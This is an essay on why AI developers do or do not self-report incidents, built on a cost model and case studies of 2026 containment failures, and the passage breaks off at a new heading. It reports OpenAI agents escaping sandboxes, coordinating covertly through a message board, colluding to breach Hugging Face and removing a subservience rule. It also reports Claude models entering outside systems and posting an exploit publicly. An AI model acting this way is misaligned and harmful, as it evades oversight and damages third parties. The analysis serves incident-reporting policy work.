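# Incentives for AI developers to self-report incidents caused by their own models

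## What self-reporting means and how a company weighs it

When an AI model does something harmful that its developer never authorised, the developer is often the first to know and sometimes the only one. Self-reporting means choosing to tell someone else. Suppose a company reviews its records and finds that, during an earlier test, its model logged in to a server belonging to an unconnected firm. The firm hasn't noticed, no regulator knows, and no journalist has asked. The company can tell the firm, or it can fix its test environment and say nothing.

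Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a very similar case. In July 2026 the company found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The two it managed to contact had not detected the intrusions.

Some executives will report an incident because they think it is right, whatever the consequences. The law has little influence on that motive, but it affects the consequences of reporting a good deal, as do customers, courts and rival companies.

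An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with software tools, such as running commands or opening web pages, with little or no human input between steps. A cyber evaluation tests how well a model can attack computer systems. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers usually switch off the model's protective filters for these tests so they can measure its full capabilities. Containment then depends on the sandbox, a computing environment that should have no route to the internet or to other systems.

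Each attempt at a task, called a run, leaves a transcript, which is a stored record of what the model wrote and did. Transcripts matter for reporting because a victim's logs may show that somebody broke in, but the developer's transcript shows which model did it and why.

An incident here is an event in which a model did something its developer had not authorised and, in doing so, entered a system or harmed or endangered systems or people. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

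### Four audiences

A developer can report an incident to the victim, the maker of any software the model exploited, a regulator, or the public. The victim needs to know what the model accessed so it can change its passwords and fix the security flaw. The software maker needs the technical details of the flaw, because its other customers remain exposed until it releases a fix, but it doesn't need to know who the victim was. A regulator can compare reports from different companies and, if it has the authority, demand more detail. The public includes customers, investors, researchers and competitors, and is usually the audience a company fears most.

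A company can tell one party about an incident without telling the others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox in July 2026 and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its first public post, OpenAI (2026) said it had disclosed the exploited flaw to the software's maker, but it did not name the product. A week later it identified the product as JFrog's Artifactory, and by then JFrog had confirmed a fix, according to Fortune (2026). On 27 July Anthropic contacted the organisations whose systems its models had entered, and on 30 July it published an account that did not name them.

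Reporting an incident to a regulator is also different from disclosing it to the public. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that California's law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, requires developers to notify a state office of certain serious incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion, but outsiders can't tell from that statement how much it told them.

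US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared AI incidents in public databases with the filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the systems. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents for which the researchers had filings from both before and after. For half of the incidents, the company had never listed even the general type of risk involved. Reluctance explains only part of the low reporting rate, because the databases cover every sort of AI harm, from faulty chatbots to biased software, and harm to outsiders belongs in a filing only if it threatens the company's finances.

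An incident disclosed to one audience also tends to become known to others, because a victim may have to explain the intrusion to its own customers and a software maker will normally announce the fix. A company should therefore count the likelihood of wider exposure among the drawbacks of telling anyone.

### The reporting calculation

Leaving conscience aside, the choice is between a cost the company will certainly bear and a larger one it may escape. Let R be the total cost of reporting: the victim's claims, lost customers, the time of lawyers and engineers, closer attention from regulators. Let C be the total cost if the company keeps quiet and someone finds out anyway, and F any penalty for breaking a legal duty to report. The discovery probability, p, is the chance that someone outside the company learns of the incident and traces it to the company's model. A company that looks only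 at expected cost reports when

R < p × (C + F).

F belongs inside the bracket because an authority cannot punish a failure to report until it knows there was something to report.

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $20 million, exposure after silence would cost $100 million, and the company has no legal duty to report. Reporting is then cheaper on average if the probability of discovery exceeds 20%. At 10%, silence costs an average of $10 million, which is $10 million less than reporting. At 50%, it costs an average of $50 million, which is $30 million more than reporting. The threshold is the cost of reporting (R) divided by the cost of exposure after silence (C + F), and the hypothetical changes below show how far each term can shift it.

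| Change from the starting case | R ($ million) | C + F ($ million) | Reporting pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Legal protection halves the cost of reporting | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Bad publicity doubles the cost of reporting | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Penalty of $1 million for not reporting | 20 | 101 | 19.8% |
| Penalty of $100 million for not reporting | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Victim's claims rise by $400 million, reported or not | 420 | 500 | 84% |

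A penalty that is small relative to the other sums has little financial effect. The last row is troubling because compensation that the company owes whether or not it reports adds to both sides of the comparison, which shrinks the relative advantage of reporting. Concealment multiplies the bill by five in the starting case, but adds less than a fifth after a very costly incident. A company may therefore have the weakest financial reason to report the most damaging incidents, unless the extra punishment for concealment grows with the damage. The difficulty of hiding bad incidents usually makes up for this.

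The risk of reporting an incident depends heavily on what other companies do. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, observe that while reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) made the same point about reputation in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, noting that a developer has reason to hold back, especially if it cannot trust its competitors to share similar incidents. The first laboratory to publish its failures would attract attention that it would largely avoid if every laboratory did the same.

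The discovery probability, p, is the chance that somebody notices the event multiplied by the chance that somebody then connects it with the model. If a victim has a 60% chance of noticing and investigators then have a 25% chance of tracing the intruder, p is 15%. That is below the 20% threshold, even though the victim will probably know it was attacked. Hugging Face, for instance, had caught and stopped its intruder days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing.

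The probability of discovery, p, rises with time and with the number of employees who know about the incident. A 5% chance of discovery each year comes to about 23% over five years if the years are independent. If ten employees know and each has a 3% chance of ever telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does is about 26%. Both figures exceed the threshold. A manager who considers only the next quarter, or only whether the victim has good logs, will underestimate p.

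The cost of exposure, C, depends on what is revealed. An intrusion that the company missed looks like an accident. If internal messages show that managers knew and said nothing, their silence is a second wrong for customers and courts to consider, and it gets worse with every month. Reporting therefore does more harm to a company that has known about an incident for a year than to one that has just learned of it, because an honest report must include the delay.

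No company can look up its probability of discovery, p, in public records, because those records leave out incidents that stayed hidden. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects public reports of agent failures. In its main set of 336 records, how incidents were disclosed accounted for much of the apparent pattern in outcomes and in how autonomously the agents had acted, and the compilers warn against reading the records as rates. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), who used criminology to study 18 incidents from that year in *Deviant Machines*, give the same warning about their own sample, which includes only incidents that were disclosed. A company therefore has to guess p, and the person guessing may well prefer a low number.

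### Why a discount for reporting need not weaken deterrence

If companies keep quiet because reporting would hurt them too much, the obvious remedy is to reduce the penalty for those who report. The objection is that a lower penalty could also weaken deterrence of the offence itself. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) answered that objection with a model that later work on self-reporting builds on.

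In an example that begins without self-reporting, a thousand firms could each do something harmful, and they would gain different amounts from it. An authority examines 10% of them at random, at $200,000 per examination, and fines each offender it catches $10 million. The expected fine for offending is therefore $1 million, so a firm offends only if it would gain at least that much. In this example, 300 firms offend, and the authority spends $20 million on 100 examinations.

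Now suppose the authority lets a firm that reports its own offense pay $990,000 and avoid examination. All 300 offenders accept, because $990,000 is less than the $1 million they would otherwise pay on average. The expected penalty has fallen by only 1%, so the offer changes the decision to offend only for the few firms whose gain lies between $990,000 and $1 million. The authority then examines 10% of the remaining 700 firms, and these 70 examinations cost $14 million. It saves $6 million with almost no loss of deterrence.

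In the formal version, an offender who reports pays a sanction r, while one who stays silent faces a sanction s with probability p. Offenders report if r is no more than ps. The authority sets r equal to ps, which leaves the expected sanction unchanged, and Kaplow and Shavell assume that a firm indifferent between the two options will report. The authority saves the cost of an examination multiplied by p and by the number of offenders. Risk-averse firms also gain, because they pay a known sanction instead of risking a larger one.

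The offer works only while firms expect to pay more if they stay silent. Suppose the authority cuts its examinations from 10% to 5% because so many firms are reporting. The expected fine for silence drops to $500,000, and no firm will pay $990,000 to avoid it. In the model, the best policy always includes examining some of those who report nothing.

The argument also applies to accidents, such as a model breaking in to another company when its developer never intended it to. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that takes precautions against releasing a pollutant and reports the releases that occur anyway. Similarly, an AI developer can improve its sandbox and monitor its models more closely, then report any escapes that still occur.

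They also consider an authority that knows harm has occurred and is looking for the culprit, as the police do after a burglary. A confession then ends the search. The right discount is s × (1 − p), so it should be large when the investigators have little to go on and small when they are closing in. With a fine of $10 million, a culprit who has a 10% chance of being caught should get $9 million off. At 80%, the discount should be $2 million. The situation is similar when a company notices that an AI agent has broken in to its systems, because the intrusion is known but the developer responsible has not been identified. If a developer that came forward on the first day got the same reduction as one that waited until investigators had its network address, the discount would be too small for the first or too large for the second.

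The paper gives reasons why real offenders often stay silent. The discount for reporting may be too small given the odds of getting caught. Some people underestimate those odds or do not realise that they have done anything reportable, and others know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. Kaplow and Shavell thought that actual discounts were often modest even where punishment was far from certain, so larger ones would bring in more reports.

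### Where AI incidents strain the model

A company must know about an incident to report it. A factory manager can usually see a spill, but an AI developer may hold evidence of an incident for months without anyone reading it. Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began a review of 141,006 runs on 23 July 2026, and the earliest intrusion it found dated from April. A developer has a reason not to look if finding an incident brings a burdensome duty or a difficult dilemma. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in badly drafted law. If a reporting duty arises only from a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for that assessment, it is in a company's interest to assess less.

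Outside examiners can miss offences too, which lowers the fine a discount scheme can charge for reporting. If the authority in the example overlooked half of the offences in the firms it examined, the expected fine for staying silent would be $500,000, and the fine for reporting would have to fall to match. Kaplow and Shavell found that such errors make self-reporting more valuable compared with enforcement that relies on examination alone. The errors still make every scheme worse in absolute terms, and an examiner could easily make one by overlooking a sandbox escape buried in a long transcript.

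The model also requires an authority that sets the fines in advance and sticks to them. After an AI incident, the costs come from many sources, including the victim's lawyers, customers, the press and perhaps several governments, and none of them can promise a total. In the model, a firm that reports swaps a gamble for a certain payment, but a developer that reports today may be taking a gamble instead. If it thinks reporting will cost either $10 million or $50 million with equal chances, the average is $30 million and its threshold for reporting rises from 20% to 30%.

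In the self-reporting model, the size of the charge is supposed to depend on the size of the harm, which can be hard to measure. For example, OpenAI disclosed that during the Hugging Face incident its models had opened two outside accounts only to read what was in them, and it is hard to put a figure on that harm. For a near miss the figure may be zero, and a system that charges for harm gives nobody a reason to report an event that did none. Yet an agent that escapes its sandbox and breaks nothing can teach other developers as much as one that does real damage, and the self-reporting model doesn't account for the value of that warning.

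### Benefits outside the formula

Some benefits of reporting are hard to value in money, and trust is the most familiar of these. Avin and colleagues distinguish trust in a product, which rests mainly on competence, from trust in people, which also rests on their motives and integrity. A company that reveals a failure it could have hidden gives evidence of its integrity that product tests cannot. But outsiders have little to compare that evidence with. In late July 2026, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not show that nothing had happened there. Customers who only count disclosed incidents will therefore rate OpenAI and Anthropic below the companies that disclosed none.

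Reporting first also lets a company influence how its incidents are understood. Anthropic used its July post to argue that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what its developer intends), and to list how they differed from OpenAI's. Those judgements may be fair, and they reached readers before any competing account. Lemieux and Abouzeid are wary of this advantage. They argue that "misalignment" is the developer's term, and that it keeps attention on the developer and away from the registries, platforms and victims whose defences also failed.

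Reporting an incident also lets a company seek help more widely. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI worked with the victim's engineers and the security firm CrowdStrike, and it brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the behaviour of AI models, for an outside assessment. A company that keeps an incident secret can hire consultants under a confidentiality agreement, but it cannot ask the field at large. Arnold and Llerena thought the unpaid help was invaluable. Within days, academics, sceptics and employees of rival laboratories were going through the published facts and asking about the sandbox, the prompts and the monitoring. Disclosing risks in advance may also help. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research in which share prices fell less after AI incidents when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk.

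The largest benefit of self-reporting goes to others. When one developer explains how its sandbox failed, every other developer can check its own, as Anthropic did in its review. The company that published was embarrassed, while its competitors could learn from the failure without being embarrassed themselves. Avin and colleagues call this a classic collective action problem, because all developers would be better off if all shared, but each is better off keeping quiet. They suggested making reports compulsory or, until then, letting companies disclose anonymously to a trusted third party that would remove the names. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), drawing on experience in other fields, concluded that reporting systems may work better for risks that the reporters have a common interest in reducing, or when combined with safe harbours, which lower or remove penalties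 for those who report as required. Sandbox failures look like such a risk only up to a point, because every laboratory wants to know how they happen but also gains when a competitor's failure makes the headlines.

### Practice before July 2026

Researchers described the problem years before agents could break into anything. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) stated that AI developers have, by default, an incentive to report mainly or only their successes. There were exceptions, such as Microsoft's account of what went wrong with its chatbot Tay, but most knowledge of incidents came from outside the companies. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, had started the public AI Incident Database, and volunteers and contractors gathered cases for the pilot by hand from public sources.

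Anthropic, a frontier developer, gave a clear example of self-reporting in April 2026, when it published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is the technical document that accompanies a new model. This one described a test of an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic was already using internally. A simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured sandbox and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model built a multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access from a system that should have reached only a few chosen services, and it emailed the researcher. Then, without being asked, it posted details of the exploit on several websites that were hard to find but public.

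The escape was part of the test, so only the posting went beyond what the company had authorised. The posting is best described as a near miss, because strangers could have accessed a working exploit but Anthropic reported no harm from it. According to a footnote, the sandbox was separate from the machine that ran the model, and in this test the model showed no ability to reach its own weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a copy) or any internal Anthropic system.

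Anthropic had little to lose by disclosing this incident. There was no outside victim to sue, and the version involved was no longer the current one. Anthropic was also limiting access to the model because of its skill at hacking, and the incident supported that decision. Staying silent carried some risk, since the exploit was on the public web and outside pilot users had early versions of the model. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what any company would do if an honest report meant telling an outside party that a model had been in that party's systems.

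Still, Anthropic disclosed more than it had to. It reported "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. In one, the model published internal technical material on a public GitHub page against the user's wishes. Anthropic also admitted that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first used them internally. But it alone chose which incidents to describe and when to publish, and it gave no date for the escape.

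Outsiders used the information they received. Before the end of the month, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, urged policymakers to consider the risk of losing control of AI, as well as the risk of criminal misuse, when dealing with the model. The AI Incident Database recorded the escape, with the developer's own system card among its sources.

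## OpenAI and Hugging Face: the victim reported first

In July 2026, OpenAI had much less choice about when to disclose an incident than Anthropic had with the Mythos escape, where no outside victim was waiting for an explanation. Hugging Face had stopped an intruder, started to reconstruct what it did and published a notice about the break-in before OpenAI realised that the intruder was a large group of its own agents. OpenAI then went public within about a day, eight weeks after some of its staff first saw agents breaking the rules.

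### Warning signs from May to July

Many of the agents worked in sandboxes, but to install software they could reach an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory, which keeps copies of public software packages. OpenAI wrote in its 26 August technical report that agents first left a stray file on this server on 20 April. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open. It attacked the package server to find a way out, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later another agent, which lacked a file it needed, left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, and they ended up using the server as a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had planned.

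On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet through it. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw forbidden internet access. This is the earliest that anyone at OpenAI is known to have noticed, and public disclosure came 56 days later.

On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the package server, and the next day a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. On-call staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym, one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations. They found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other machines, but advised that the run did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test were inside Hugging Face's production systems.

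Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the server out. On 5 July responders found an unauthorised user account and scripts for running commands on the server, which meant somebody had taken it over. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI reported one of the flaws to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to the internet.

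OpenAI says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July outage. That is believable, but on-call staff had described the message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. Several people each knew part of what had happened. Even if one person had known all of it, OpenAI would still have had no known victim to notify, and the event would have looked like a near miss. A search for contact with outside systems could have identified victims, because agents had been using strangers' Hugging Face credentials since 13 May.

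### Four days in July

Agents were active in Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped them, then used AI to work out what had happened. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), filters on leading commercial models blocked this work because it involved malware, so the company switched to another model, GLM. Such filters affect the probability of discovery because a victim with no alternative model would have taken longer to reconstruct the attack. OpenAI, the company responsible for the attack, builds such commercial models itself.

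Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* cites a Reuters report that Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised the agents were its own.

OpenAI responded to the notice as a worried customer, asking Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The technical report dates this enquiry to 17 July. Simon Willison's blog post *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a video of a talk by OpenAI staff. Neither account suggests that OpenAI suspected its own models at that point.

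An alarm about a different attack eventually led OpenAI to the answer. The agents had gone on to attack OpenAI's own research network, where a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. OpenAI's controls had missed the earlier attack on another organization, and if the agents had stopped on 13 July, the company might have had no reason to investigate.

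On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's platform, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them during its own response to the breach. It added that its investigation had found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package server, which meant that the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

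OpenAI published its disclosure one day after it made the connection, five days after the victim's notice and eight days after the intrusion ended.

### What silence would have cost

After that exchange, Hugging Face had almost everything it needed to name OpenAI. It knew which credentials the intruder had taken, had a network name that belonged to OpenAI, and had received a request from OpenAI to revoke some of the same credentials. It also had the agent's own logs, from which it reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions in a timeline that skybrian excerpts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

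The chance of discovery was therefore close to 100%. In the earlier example, where reporting costs $20 million and exposure after silence costs $100 million, a 95% chance of discovery makes the average cost of silence $95 million. Reporting would be cheaper even if it cost four times as much as assumed. This holds without any penalty for failing to report, and KQED found that California's law did not require a report. Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule for a culprit whom investigators are about to catch, the authority would discount the penalty for a confession by only 5% if the chance of being caught were 95%.

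Complete silence was probably not a serious option for OpenAI after 20 July. It could more plausibly have told Hugging Face privately and asked it to keep OpenAI's name quiet, or spent several weeks confirming the facts before publishing. But Hugging Face had little reason to agree to secrecy, since it had already announced the breach and gone to the FBI, and its customers would want to know who was responsible. A long delay would have let Hugging Face, or someone else with the evidence, name OpenAI first. It would also have made OpenAI's earlier record look worse, because OpenAI can attribute its inaction in May and June to poor communication between teams but could not have explained silence after 20 July that way.

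The more revealing decision came before OpenAI knew what had happened. Its responders found Hugging Face's credentials and contacted the company, as is ordinary security practice. They did not know that doing so would identify their own employer as the intruder. Until then, OpenAI would have been identified only if Hugging Face or the FBI recognised the server's name, which was likely but not certain. A company that suspected the truth might have consulted its lawyers before contacting Hugging Face.

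Disclosure quickly created problems for OpenAI. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reported that within a week Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' records and provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defence. California sued in November. But Hugging Face could have made the same request if it had identified OpenAI on its own, probably in a less friendly tone. As it was, Delangue contributed a warm quotation to OpenAI's first announcement, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face's security staff access to its models for defensive work.

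### How the rest of the story came out

The disclosure of 21 July was brief, and OpenAI called its findings preliminary. It covered the models' escape, the flaw they used and the break-in at Hugging Face. It did not mention the message board, the outage or anything staff had seen before July. Those facts emerged over the following weeks, and at each stage outsiders already had some of the evidence or were asking for it.

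| Date | What OpenAI added | Days after first disclosure | Outside pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Agents had used four accounts on four other services, and a few more in other tests | 7 | Hugging Face had just published its own technical timeline, and Axios was asking about a second company |
| 5 August | Agents had been exchanging messages since May, and their activity had caused the July outage | 15 | Delangue had asked for the agents' records |
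| 26 August | Staff had seen warning signs in late May and on 27 June | 36 | Independent investigators published the same day |
| 17 September | OpenAI had notified Hugging Face about further activity on 13 May | 58 | An outside researcher had found the activity |

The second company in the first row was Modal, which rents out computing power. Agents broke into a program that one of Modal's customers was running and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. In Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), a Modal representative stressed that the customer's code was at fault and that Modal's platform was intact. Modal had a commercial reason to say this publicly whatever OpenAI did. Each additional company that an agent affects has its own reason to give an account, which makes an incident harder to keep quiet.

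OpenAI also stated in its 28 July update that it had found no other activity of comparable severity or scale. This left open how many smaller incidents there were.

On 5 August two OpenAI employees, the safety researcher Eric Wallace and the security engineer Michael Dalton, spoke about the incident at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. They traced the breach to events months earlier, according to *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026). They were frank about the models and the flaws in OpenAI's network, but seem to have been less frank about the staff. Willison's detailed timeline, made from the video, includes the outage and the first messages but omits the team that noticed the agents in late May and the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue.

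Both of those facts appeared on 26 August, in OpenAI's 37-page technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made them its headline. The delay has an innocent explanation, since SC Media reported that OpenAI was still working through more than 7 billion log entries at the time of the talk. But OpenAI should have found it much easier to establish what an on-call team decided on 27 June than what hundreds of agents did. The facts that reflected worst on the company's judgement came out last, which is also the order a firm worried about lawsuits would have chosen.

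OpenAI still deserves credit for disclosing that its staff had seen the agents misbehaving six weeks before the attack. Hugging Face could tell from its logs that OpenAI's agents had attacked it, but only OpenAI had evidence of what its staff had seen. A court or a former employee might eventually have brought that evidence out, but Hugging Face had nothing that could force OpenAI to disclose it in August.

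### What METR and Redwood could check

OpenAI also let outsiders examine some of the evidence. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. About 1,200 agents worked together through the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

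According to Redwood Research, the agreement with OpenAI restricted them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack. Almost all the data they analysed came from 7 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at that week, but Redwood Research gave the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July in the web version.

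The investigation did not cover the first messages in May, the attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July, or the conduct of OpenAI's staff. The report is good evidence of what the agents did during the worst week, but the public has only OpenAI's account of who at the company knew about the agents, when they knew, and why they told nobody outside.

An investigation of this kind can still make self-reporting more credible. METR's researchers had read the agents' messages, so OpenAI could not safely publish an account of that week that the researchers would contradict the same day. This benefit was limited to the agreed scope, and the next discovery came from outside it.

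### The finding about 13 May

In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, a 27-year-old independent researcher in Bielefeld, Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts. The agents had used the accounts to send unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May, nearly two months before the July break-in. He and other researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents had been mapping or testing Hugging Face's network for a way in. They found no sign that the agents succeeded, and neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing was part of the July attack. Reuters broke the story, which appeared in Claims Journal as *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).

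Two outside experts supported the attribution. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, said the activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee". Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, agreed that the agents were OpenAI's and called the probing a "clear warning sign".

OpenAI had already published a passage about 13 May in its technical report. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run needed a missing protein database file. This run was allowed to use the internet through a controlled service. The agent guessed that Hugging Face might have the file and searched for it there with a user's access token, a digital key that somebody had already exposed online. In that passage, OpenAI mentioned one token but no second account and no files sent to Hugging Face's servers.

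The report's table of key events has no entry for 13 May. The next entry after 12 May is 26 May, when agents wrote to a Hugging Face repository, which the table calls the "earliest confirmed file written to an external platform". If Wiedermann-Moeller is right, agents had sent files to Hugging Face 13 days earlier, and OpenAI's chronology was wrong unless it used a narrower definition of a written file.

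The company had been fairly open about what happened on 26 May. It disclosed that agents had found six exposed Hugging Face tokens, used them to create a repository, and set up a small program on Hugging Face that relayed their web traffic. It said it had no evidence linking this to the breach that Hugging Face announced in July. A careful reader in August could therefore have learned that agents had been misusing Hugging Face accounts since May, but not that they had apparently been testing the site for weaknesses.

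OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had disclosed the 13 May event in its report and had privately notified Hugging Face about the activity that Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. The report did disclose the exposed token, but not the probing. No public evidence shows whether OpenAI knew about the probing in August and left it out, or had not found it. It seems more likely that OpenAI had not found it, because the company would have gained little from an omission that outsiders could uncover.

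Wiedermann-Moeller argued that catching the behaviour in May could have prevented the much larger incident in July. That may overestimate OpenAI's process at the time, since the evaluations continued after staff caught related behaviour in late May and again in June.

Hegel could recognise the May activity because, after July, researchers knew how OpenAI's agents behaved, which services they used and roughly when they had been active. A company that discloses its largest incident therefore makes its smaller ones easier to trace and harder to keep quiet.

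### Other incidents, and whether disclosure became faster

Outsiders also found that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki to coordinate. OpenAI acknowledged this after staying quiet for weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported on 7 September in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*. Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The wiki was dormant, with no security team reading its logs and no anxious customers, so OpenAI had little reason to expect that anyone would notice. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI went public about a day after it learned that its own agents were responsible.

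Researchers also linked OpenAI's agents to malicious activity on RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective found the activity. The two cases need different remedies. A penalty for silence or a reward for reporting might have changed what OpenAI did about the wiki, but it could have helped with RubyGems only by giving the company a reason to search harder for such activity by its agents.

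The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced another containment failure. It had paused a pre-release model after the model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. This looks like the most voluntary of OpenAI's disclosures that summer, since no victim was known to be pressing for an explanation. Still, anyone might have come across the post, so it was harder to hide than an entry in a private log. KQED dated the announcement to 20 July but didn't say when OpenAI discovered the incident, so the delay between discovery and disclosure can't be calculated.

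It is also hard to tell how quickly OpenAI reported the September incident. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company must have known about the access by the first day of the pause, but the pause dates do not show when it told anyone outside.

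These cases do not establish that OpenAI became faster at disclosing incidents. The shortest measurable delay was one day, in July, when the victim already had the evidence. The wiki incident came out later that summer, after a delay of weeks.

OpenAI did change how it reports incidents. When it confirmed the wiki incident, it said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such events and promised a framework within weeks. On 17 September it published six more incidents, the first under the new framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient".

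A standing framework can make each incident easier to report, because readers pay less attention to one entry in a regular series than to a sudden confession, and employees no longer have to argue over every case from the beginning. But the company still decides what goes into the series. OpenAI also introduced the framework after outsiders had embarrassed it more than once, so it is hard to tell a change of policy from a sensible response to a higher risk of discovery.

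### Changes to the incident process

Most of the reforms OpenAI promised in August are internal. OpenAI admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. It already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and it promised to add a procedure for misaligned behaviour. The procedure is meant to specify which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

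OpenAI is also extending its automated monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around security. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

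That rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June, when the responders had a genuine alert and understood much of what the agents were doing, but had to find a reason to stop the evaluation. Under the rule, staff who receive a severe alert need a reason to let the evaluation continue.

OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this type of behaviour, so the estimate probably makes them look more effective than they would be against an unfamiliar kind of escape.

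The August plan offers much less to outside victims. OpenAI promised to assign responsibility for decisions including "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate". It set time limits for alerting its own staff and for pausing a run, but none for telling a company whose systems its agents had entered.

Better monitoring will still affect that choice indirectly, because each alert records when OpenAI learned about a problem and who was warned. In July the company could truthfully say that its incident leaders had not known about the message board. If a monitor pages those leaders next time, OpenAI will no longer be able to say that, and any later silence will be much harder to excuse.

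## Anthropic: searching old test records for incidents nobody had noticed

When OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face already had the network name of one of OpenAI's servers. Anthropic faced no such pressure. The evidence of its intrusions was in stored transcripts, and the first two victims it managed to reach had not noticed them.

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It searched 141,006 runs in which a Claude model might have been able to reach the internet. On the first day it found transcripts suggesting that some models had done so, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations. It had identified three intrusions by the end of Friday. On Monday it notified Irregular, the company that built the test environments, and began contacting the victims. It published its account on Thursday 30 July, while still trying to reach the third victim.

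### What the models did

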